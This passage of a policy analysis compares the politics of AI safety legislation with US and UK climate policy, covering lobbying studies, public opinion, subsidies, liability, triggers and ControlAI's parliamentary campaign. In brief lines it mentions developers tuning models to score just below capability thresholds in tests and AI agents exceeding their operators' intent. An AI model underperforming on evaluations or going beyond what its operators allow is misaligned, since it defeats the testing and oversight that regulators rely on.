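The main tool was **cap and trade**, in which a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes, and the government gives each 75 one-tonne permits. The first can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. If each cuts 25 tonnes, the total cost is $1,500. If the first instead cuts 50 tonnes and sells its 25 spare permits to the second, the same reduction costs $500. Economists like the method for this reason. Voters may like it less because it raises the price of petrol and electricity.

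The Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats gave up in the summer of 2010, when they were a handful of votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Meng lists the usual explanations: Democrats lost their 60th seat when Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put healthcare first, and the conservative Tea Party movement was growing. The small shortfall also suggests that the bill was close to a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule may have mattered as much as any of these.

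### What companies spent on climate lobbying

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimates that companies and other organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Brulle searched lobbying disclosures for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", found 64,162 relevant reports, and assigned each industry's spending in proportion.

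Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies with $370 million and transport companies with $252 million. Together with general business associations, these industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. But utilities that burned a lot of natural gas spent some of that money lobbying for carbon limits, because the limits would hurt their coal-burning competitors more.

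Brulle also compared spending with what Congress was doing:

| Congress | Hearings on climate | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying, $ million (2016 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 18 | 64 | 58.1 |
| 2003–04 | 7 | 80 | 57.7 |
| 2005–06 | 20 | 100 | 92.5 |
| 2007–08 | 157 | 124 | 442.8 |
| 2009–10 | 107 | 248 | 715.5 |
| 2011–12 | 41 | 114 | 315.3 |
| 2013–14 | 53 | 234 | 228.9 |
| 2015–16 | 51 | 92 | 153.8 |

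Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but spending on lobbying was less than a third as high. Republicans now held the House, many of the bills were meant to hinder climate action, and hardly anyone expected a major law to pass. Lobbying budgets are therefore probably a better sign of a likely law than the number of bills. The jump in AI companies' lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 is a similar sign.

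### How much the lobbying mattered

Brulle didn't try to estimate influence, and spending doesn't measure it. He cites research on 98 policy issues in which the side with more resources had no consistent advantage, but the side defending existing policy had a large one.

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, both economists, did estimate the effect for Waxman-Markey. Their first problem was that companies often misstate what they want, so they used share prices to work out who stood to gain or lose:

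1. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the bill would become law. The price of the bet gave its estimated chance of passing at any moment.
2. Meng and Rode compared changes in that chance with changes in the share price of each listed company that lobbied on the bill. Suppose an oil refiner's shares fell by 0.5% relative to the market whenever the chance rose by 10 percentage points. Going from no chance to certainty would then cost the refiner about 5% of its value.
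3. They compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying. Companies with more at stake in either direction spent more.
4. They put the results into a mathematical model of companies competing to influence a law, and used it to calculate how likely the bill would have been to pass if nobody had lobbied.

EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* estimates that the climate bill had a 42% chance of passing with lobbying and would have had a 55% chance without it. The companies expected to gain from the bill, including General Electric, outspent those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains that the researchers valued the 13-point difference at about $60 billion, which is 13% of an earlier $467 billion estimate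 of the damage the bill would have prevented worldwide. Companies had spent roughly $700 million on lobbying, so each dollar was associated with more than $80 of expected damage, much of it to people in other countries.

A fall of 13 points is large, but it doesn't mean that lobbying caused the bill to fail. If the model is right, the bill would fail in 58 of 100 repeats of 2009 with lobbying, and 45 of those failures would have happened without it. That leaves less than a one-in-four chance that lobbying made the difference. The model may be wrong, because share prices move for many reasons and nobody can observe how Congress would have acted without lobbyists. The finding that opponents' spending had more effect per dollar is easier to believe, since it agrees with the research on existing policy that Brulle cites.

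### What moved public concern

Public concern about climate change has gone up and down for more than 20 years. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* reports that 26% of Americans worried about it "a great deal" in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010. The share has been about 40% or higher since 2017 and reached 44% in March 2026 (Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*).

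Worry and priority are very different, as with AI. How important climate change seems to be depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you worry about it a great deal? (Gallup, March 2026) | 44% of adults |
| Should it be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress? (Yale and George Mason, April 2026) | 49% of registered voters |
| Should it be a top priority? (Pew, January 2021) | 38% of adults, 15th of 19 issues |
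| What is the country's most important problem? (Gallup, seven polls) | No more than 1% named climate change, pollution or the environment |
| Are you taking part in a campaign about it? (Yale and George Mason, April 2026) | 2% of registered voters |

The third result comes from Axios (2021). In the same seven polls, Gallup found that no more than 1% named advances in computers or technology as the top problem. The second and last results come from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by research centres at Yale and George Mason universities that study how people think and talk about the climate. In that survey, 31% said they would vote only for a congressional candidate who supported more renewable energy, but 59% said the issue wouldn't decide their vote. Most voters still don't choose candidates on this issue after decades of warnings, so AI safety campaigners shouldn't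 assume that concern will turn into votes just because time passes.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern for 2002–2010. It tested the index against extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, advocacy campaigns, the economy, and **elite cues**, the signals politicians send about what their supporters should think. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements about climate action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures and when unemployment rose. News coverage also had an effect, but much of it reflected what politicians were saying. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little.

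Brulle and Jenkins write in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* strongly raised public concern for about a year, until Republicans began a sustained effort to question the danger.

The result on weather may not hold for later years. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017). But three years is a small sample, and Donald Trump was first elected between the last two polls. Politicians respond to public opinion as well as shape it, so the study may overstate their influence.

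The widening split between the parties suggests that politicians have a large influence on public opinion about climate change. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures. By 2026 those figures were 28% and 90%, although the scientific evidence had become stronger. The parties were also 56 points apart in 2026 on whether the government should do more (Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026)).

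Opinion on AI was less divided in September 2026, but President Trump had already called the danger a hoax, the word he has often used for climate change. If elite cues work the same way for AI, polls that repeat the September questions should show Republicans becoming less worried even if the evidence of danger doesn't change.

### Free riding abroad or conflict at home

For about 30 years, most scholars treated climate change as a free-riding problem between countries. Some evidence for this view comes from 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. But a senator who wanted to protect coal companies had just as much reason to vote for it as one who was worried about free riders, and saying that other countries must go first sounds better than admitting that donors would lose money.

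Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and found the evidence for the free-riding theory weak. They argued that if the theory were right, countries would match one another's efforts and do nothing without an agreement to stop free riding, but many governments have adopted climate policies without waiting for one. Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) criticised this argument in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, and Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

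Even a free rider would probably do something about climate change. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, including $25 in the United States. A selfish American government should still be willing to pay up to $25 to avoid emitting it. The free-rider theory therefore predicts that countries will do too little rather than nothing, and a few countries acting alone doesn't refute it.

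*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) offers a better way to tell the two theories apart. A free rider is happy for others to cut emissions, while an **obstructionist** wants nobody to cut them, because any cut reduces the value of what the obstructionist owns. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which makes sense for a country that sells oil but would make little sense for a free rider.

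"Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change" describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that warm the climate, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as beach houses. The contest becomes "existential" when one side could lose everything, and that side will fight a policy however much it would benefit society. The balance can shift over time, because a coal company that is losing value has less to spend on politics and a coastal town that floods every year has more reason to organise.

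Domestic political conflict explains Congress's record on climate policy better than free riding among countries or events abroad. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without requiring China to do anything in return, and repealed much of it in 2025 after Republicans won the presidency and the Senate.

### Wind farms in Ontario

Domestic conflict over climate policy doesn't always involve large companies. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that guaranteed a good price for wind power and took away local communities' right to refuse turbines. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region.

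*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) examines how much support the Liberals lost over wind turbines in Ontario's 2011 election. Comparing places with and without turbines usually misleads, since developers may avoid communities likely to resist. In Ontario, developers mostly built where the wind was strong, and communities couldn't stop them. Stokes could therefore treat wind speed almost like a lottery that decided which communities got turbines. The method works if windy places had no other reason to turn against the Liberals.

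The governing party's vote fell by 4–10% in precincts with a turbine or a proposal for one, compared with similar precincts without one, and the effect extended 3 km from the site. The same voters hardly punished the federal Liberals, who had nothing to do with the law. They evidently knew which government was responsible, so the policy was traceable in Arnold's sense.

Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes because of the turbines, out of more than 4 million cast across the province. But the party finished one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed rural anger over wind, and the government effectively stopped approving new turbines. A few thousand angry neighbours had more influence than the 90% who liked wind power, because the neighbours changed their votes over it.

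Local opposition to wind farms targets part of the solution to climate change, but with AI it targets data centres, which AI companies need. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 58% of voters opposed data centres in their area, while 50% supported local wind farms. AI safety campaigners therefore have an ally in local residents that climate campaigners often lacked, although residents may lose interest once the data centre goes somewhere else.

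### Why subsidies passed where carbon prices failed

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. Official estimates put the cost of its climate and energy measures at about $370 billion over ten years, although most of the tax credits had no limit on their total cost. The credits rewarded companies for generating clean electricity and making batteries, and households for buying electric cars.

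The Senate split 50–50 on the subsidies in 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. The Democrats therefore needed every one of their senators, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement, but he helped write the subsidies.

Democrats passed a law by using the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule. A carbon tax could have gone through the same procedure, so this doesn't explain why they chose subsidies.

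A carbon price and subsidies differ mainly in who notices the cost. The average American accounts for about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a price of $25 a tonne would cost around $375 per person, and people would see part of it whenever they filled the car. The 2022 subsidies cost about $110 per person a year, but the money came from the general budget, where hardly anyone could see it. The gains went to battery makers, utilities and wind developers, which knew what the law was worth to them. In Wilson's terms, Democrats had turned entrepreneurial politics into client politics.

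Public opinion doesn't explain the change as well. Worry about climate change was higher in 2022 than in 2010, but in 2021 climate ranked 15th among the 19 issues Pew asked about.

Meng and Rode had suggested something similar for carbon pricing. In their model, giving more free permits to the companies that stood to lose weakened those companies' opposition and made a bill more likely to pass. Colgan and colleagues point out that Britain's Parliament compensated slave-owners when it abolished slavery. Paying opponents can be the cheapest way to pass a good law, even when it is distasteful.

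### How much of the law survived

Supporters hoped these winners would protect the law from a later Congress. Most of the new factory investment went to Republican-held districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Johnson not to repeal all the credits.

The test was the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025.

| Part of the 2022 law | Main beneficiaries | What the 2025 law did |
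|---|---|---|
| Credit for electric cars | Car buyers and carmakers | Ended it in September 2025 |
| Credits for home efficiency and rooftop solar | Homeowners and installers | Ended them in December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Developers | Limited them to projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Utilities and manufacturers | Kept them into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
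| Larger credit for capturing carbon | Oil, gas and ethanol companies | Kept it, and raised it for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Fee on methane leaks | The general public | Postponed it by ten years |

Having concentrated winners helped only some provisions survive. Homeowners, a diffuse group, lost their credits within months, and the fee that benefited everyone was lost too. But wind and solar developers are as concentrated as nuclear companies and still did much worse. The provisions that survived mostly had supporters in the party that now controlled Congress.

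The letter from the 18 Republicans made little difference. Nearly all those still in the House voted for the final bill, which passed by 218 votes to 214. Two of its supporters could have defeated it by switching sides. But the bill also extended the 2017 tax cuts, and few Republicans were willing to give those up to protect a battery factory. The climate law was also less than three years old, so many of the people who would have worked in the new factories didn't yet know they would, and couldn't defend their jobs.

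The deadline for starting new wind and solar projects passed in July 2026. Rules that Congress never wrote into law have been even easier to remove. After Waxman-Markey failed, President Obama used the Environmental Protection Agency's existing powers to limit emissions. In February 2026 the agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for many of those limits. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto any bill restoring the rules or the credits.

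### How far the comparison with AI holds

The politics of AI safety resemble those of climate policy, because a few rich companies would bear much of the cost of protecting the whole world. If Meng and Rode are right, companies that oppose a law also get more for each dollar they spend on lobbying than companies that support it. Leading the Future's campaign against state AI laws looks more like obstruction than free riding, because a free rider would be content to let California act.

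Time is the most important difference. The climate scientist James Hansen warned a Senate committee in 1988 that global warming had begun, and Congress took 34 years to pass a major law against it. Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026 was about the end of the decade. If Coxon is even roughly right, Congress won't have time to let one bill fail, as Waxman-Markey did, and try again 12 years later.

Delay also affects the balance of power differently in climate policy and AI policy. Colgan and colleagues expect climate damage to turn more and more property owners against fossil fuels. The danger from AI may not create a growing group of victims in this way, and the companies that a law would restrict are becoming richer. On their theory, climate laws should therefore become easier to pass over time, and AI laws harder.

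Climate risk is also easier to measure than AI risk. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and economists can put a rough price on a tonne of it. Legislators can therefore set a carbon tax or decide how many permits to issue, but nobody yet has a comparable unit for measuring AI risk. Still, Republicans and Democrats disagree about the climate despite decades of measurement, so better evidence on AI might not resolve political disagreement either.

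AI policy has no obvious equivalent of the clean energy subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. A subsidised wind farm can replace a coal plant because both make electricity. Money for AI safety research may make models safer, but it doesn't give customers a reason to stop using dangerous ones.

Some AI developers ask for rules, just as some large companies asked for climate legislation. Several of those companies belonged to a coalition that supported cap and trade, and some of these also belonged to a coal industry group that opposed it. Brulle describes research by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach that interprets this as hedging, because the companies preferred no law but wanted to influence any that passed. They stopped lobbying for a climate law once one no longer seemed likely. Anthropic has gone further by paying for a campaign for stronger safeguards, but it did so while regulation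 looked increasingly likely. What it does if Congress loses interest will be better evidence of whether it is also hedging.

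## Matching a remedy to the cause

Most remedies for legislative neglect act on only one cause. Briefing legislators, for example, does not help get a bill onto the calendar. Governments have tried most of these remedies on other dangers, so there is some evidence about each, though little of it comes from AI.

### Making prevention visible

If voters would reward prevention but don't notice it, a government can publish what it is preparing for. A **risk register** lists possible disasters, with estimates of how likely and harmful each one is. Britain has published one since 2008, and for years pandemic flu was near the top. Even so, the public inquiry into Covid concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

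Congress tried something similar with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, according to Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), who wrote the first assessment at the think tank RAND. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by setting up a committee of federal agencies to assess the risks and report on whether the government could keep functioning through them, as described in *Senate Report 117-254*.

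*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) notes that the Act had bipartisan support and defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The assessment came out in late October 2024 and covered AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Two years later Congress had still not passed a law aimed at AI catastrophe. Under the Act, a new assessment is due only every ten years, an interval much better suited to supervolcanoes than to AI.

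An audit may do more than a register, because it gives a specific organisation something to fix. In 2014 NASA's inspector general criticised the agency's asteroid search as loosely organised, and in January 2016 NASA set up an office to run planetary defence. An auditor could report each year how many frontier models the federal testing institute had examined before release, and how many of the institute's jobs were vacant. Local newspapers could then print these figures beside the local representative's vote on the institute's budget, which would help with the traceability problem Arnold described.

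### Giving somebody a stake in safety

The people an AI catastrophe would kill are too numerous to organise, but a legislature can give smaller groups a financial reason to want safety. Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models do. Compulsory insurance gives insurers a similar incentive, since they lose money when developers are careless, and they can charge careless developers higher premiums.

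Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry insurance. Since 1975 every operator has also had to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer took its ratings into account when setting premiums. Plant safety improved a great deal, but federal rules also became stricter, so insurance accounts for only part of the improvement. The Act also caps what the industry has to pay, which leaves the public with the largest losses.

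AI liability has the same problem on a larger scale, because a company can't pay more than it owns. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, about ten times what OpenAI or Anthropic is worth, and an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed higher damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Suppose a careless practice causes a $100 million accident once every ten years on average. Each year it also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, which no company could pay for. The expected cost of that larger accident is $10 billion a year. To make the company bear that cost, a court would have to add about $100 billion to the damages for each small accident.

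A threat like that would get a board's attention, but the court would need to know that the chance was 1 in 10,000, and experts disagree about numbers like this. Insurers face the same uncertainty, and in late 2025 several American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If Congress made insurance compulsory, it might have to cover the largest losses itself. Like Yandle's bootleggers, large developers might welcome the requirement, because start-ups would struggle to find an insurer.

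A legislature can also pay for expert advocates. Most American states have an office that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed utilities lower profits in states with such an office. A federal office could represent the public when an agency writes AI rules, so that AI companies aren't the only experts the agency hears from. The office would be of little use until Congress created a regulator to hear its arguments.

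### Keeping a measure going after the alarm

Supporters who expect attention to be brief can do slow work such as drafting a bill in advance. ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a complete law to ban superintelligence there. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, the same day as Jacob Coxon's warning, too soon for anyone to have written it in response.

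A bill that is ready when a crisis hits may not suit that crisis. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Members of Congress had very little time to ask whether those powers would have prevented the attacks. Holding hearings on a draft before a crisis makes this kind of mismatch less likely.

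A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a **trigger** is met. For example, Congress could require licences once the testing institute finds that a model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Members who doubt the danger could vote for this rule with little reluctance, because they expect it never to take effect.

American unemployment insurance has a trigger that automatically extends benefits when a state's unemployment passes a threshold. But Congress tightened the thresholds in 1981, and few states met them in the recession of the early 1990s, so Congress had to pass an emergency extension anyway. A trigger based on AI abilities could easily be wrong too, since the abilities that matter may change within a year or two. A developer would also have an incentive to make its model score just below the threshold in tests.

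Funding can outlast public alarm if Congress commits it for several years. In 2004 Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years, so that companies developing treatments for biological attacks could count on a buyer. It later moved roughly $2 billion of that money to other health programmes. A later Congress can still take money from such a fund, but it has to act to do so, whereas a yearly budget can shrink simply because nobody is paying attention.

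The British Climate Change Committee is probably the best model for a standing body. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act of 2008. It recommends a limit on national emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead, and Parliament votes on the limit. Every year the committee reports on whether the country is on course, and ministers have to reply even if the public has lost interest. By 2024 British emissions were about half their 1990 level. The decline of coal explains much of the fall, and nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen without the committee.

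Such a body is also vulnerable to politics. The Conservatives supported the Act in 2008, but in October 2025 they promised to repeal it. They had a democratic argument, because every long-term fund, trigger or fixed target leaves the next elected majority with less to decide. An expiry date would let that majority decide again, but it would also bring another fight over renewal, like the one Congress has failed to settle over the pandemic preparedness law.

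### Speaking for later voters

Some legislatures have tried to correct short horizons directly. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term questions and respond to a government report on the future once each parliamentary term, but they rarely handle bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee gave politicians a place to discuss the long term without party conflict but had little direct influence on legislation.

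Wales went further in 2015, passing a law that requires public bodies to consider later generations and creates a Future Generations Commissioner to review how well they do so. The bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them. The commissioner opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister also said the country couldn't afford the road, so it's hard to tell how much the commissioner influenced the decision.

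Stronger offices have been short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could delay bills by asking for time to study them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor. Hungary gave an ombudsman for future generations considerable powers in 2008, then merged the post into a general ombudsman's office four years later. These two cases suggest, though they don't prove, that legislators are more willing to tolerate such offices when they can ignore them.

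A more basic problem with using these remedies for AI is that they were designed for harms that arrive after today's politicians have retired. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, most of the people at risk can already vote.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

Legislators who don't understand the danger may only need someone to explain it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used to do this kind of work. It wrote reports on scientific questions from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it to save about $22 million a year.

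ControlAI does something similar from outside, with a policy it wants legislators to support. Starting in December 2024, about three of its staff offered British politicians individual briefings on extinction risk, then asked each one to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

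lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let it comment on a draft. They declare this themselves. The signatures are public, so the count is easy to trust, but politicians who agree to a meeting are presumably more open to persuasion than those who don't. The total also includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The roughly 46 members of the House of Commons who had signed made up about 7% of that chamber.

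No law had followed by 18 November 2026, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, adequate liability and any power to halt a model's deployment.

The campaign did lead to a good deal of parliamentary activity:

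- In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)).
- In March, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.
- In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill. The government refused, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported.
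- On 19 November Ben Lake, who had signed the statement, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

The closest thing to a legal result is a clause that the government itself proposed on 19 October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the March amendment had tried to change. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the clause leaves the details to later regulations,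 which could make it narrow or broad.

ControlAI may have made ministers more willing to act, but incidents over the summer also gave them reason to. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The government's own AI Security Institute was one of the organisations that reported them. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

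lgonza compares ControlAI with other British campaigns. Four of them show how poorly the number of signatures predicts a law.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 1 year | Referendum in 2016, which many others had also demanded |
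| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | No law |
| ControlAI | 125 members of several legislatures | 16 months | No law by mid-November 2026 |

In the two campaigns that succeeded, party leaders feared losing votes to a rival over the issue. ControlAI had mostly persuaded members who don't control Parliament's timetable. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they get so little time. The AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

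Briefings from campaigners carry the same risk as briefings from companies, because whoever explains the problem often gets to write the law. A legislature with its own experts would be better able to check drafts from either group.

### Extinction or nearer harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act afterwards. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, and extinction came last with 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act, which fits how strongly people feel about data centres.

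Supporters of leading with extinction can point to ControlAI's success rate in meetings. They can also cite experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk didn't reduce concern about nearer harms. This is evidence against critics' common fear that talking about extinction crowds out other problems.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a legislator warned in a private briefing can act by signing an amendment, while an ordinary reader reached by a mass campaign can do little except worry. The main drawback of leading with nearer harms is that legislators may respond with a law about those harms alone. A campaign about water use could lead to a better cooling system but no safety testing. Leading with nearer harms is therefore most useful when arguing for measures that also help against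 catastrophe. For example, a rule requiring companies to report when an agent hacks a hospital would also cover early signs of a loss of control.

### A choice for Congress in early 2027

Suppose that in February 2027 the diagnosis is as follows. Most members would vote to make the federal testing institute permanent and to require incident reports. The companies hardly object, but leaders haven't scheduled a vote, and the alarm of September is fading. The chance of ending up with a working institute is then:

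chance of a vote × chance of passing if there is one × chance that Congress keeps paying

With invented but plausible figures of 20%, 90% and 30%, the result is 5.4%.

| Remedy | What it changes | Chance of a working institute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.4% |
| Campaign to alarm the public | Passing rises from 90% to 95% | 5.7% |
| Finished text, ready to go into a must-pass bill | A vote rises from 20% to 60% | 16% |
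| Five years of funding at once | Continued payment rises from 30% to 70% | 13% |
| Finished text and five years of funding | Both of these | 38% |

The remedies that fit are a bill drafted in advance and a multi-year fund. The drafted bill could be added to the annual defence policy bill, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act was. The defence policy bill is hard for a president to stop, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of it in December 2020. The fund would need a separate spending law. Using the defence policy bill carries some risk because opponents can use it too. In late 2025, House leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to it.

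A campaign to alarm the public or more briefings for members who already agree would accomplish little here. A committee for the future would take months to set up and couldn't schedule a vote. Adding strict liability would be counterproductive, because it would give the companies a reason to fight a bill they had been prepared to accept.

The diagnosis would be different for licensing, because nobody has shown that a majority wants it. Leaders tend to drop disputed measures from must-pass bills, so its supporters would do better to spend 2027 briefing undecided members and asking for hearings on a draft. The same applies to the testing institute if it loses a vote, since that would mean it never had a majority.
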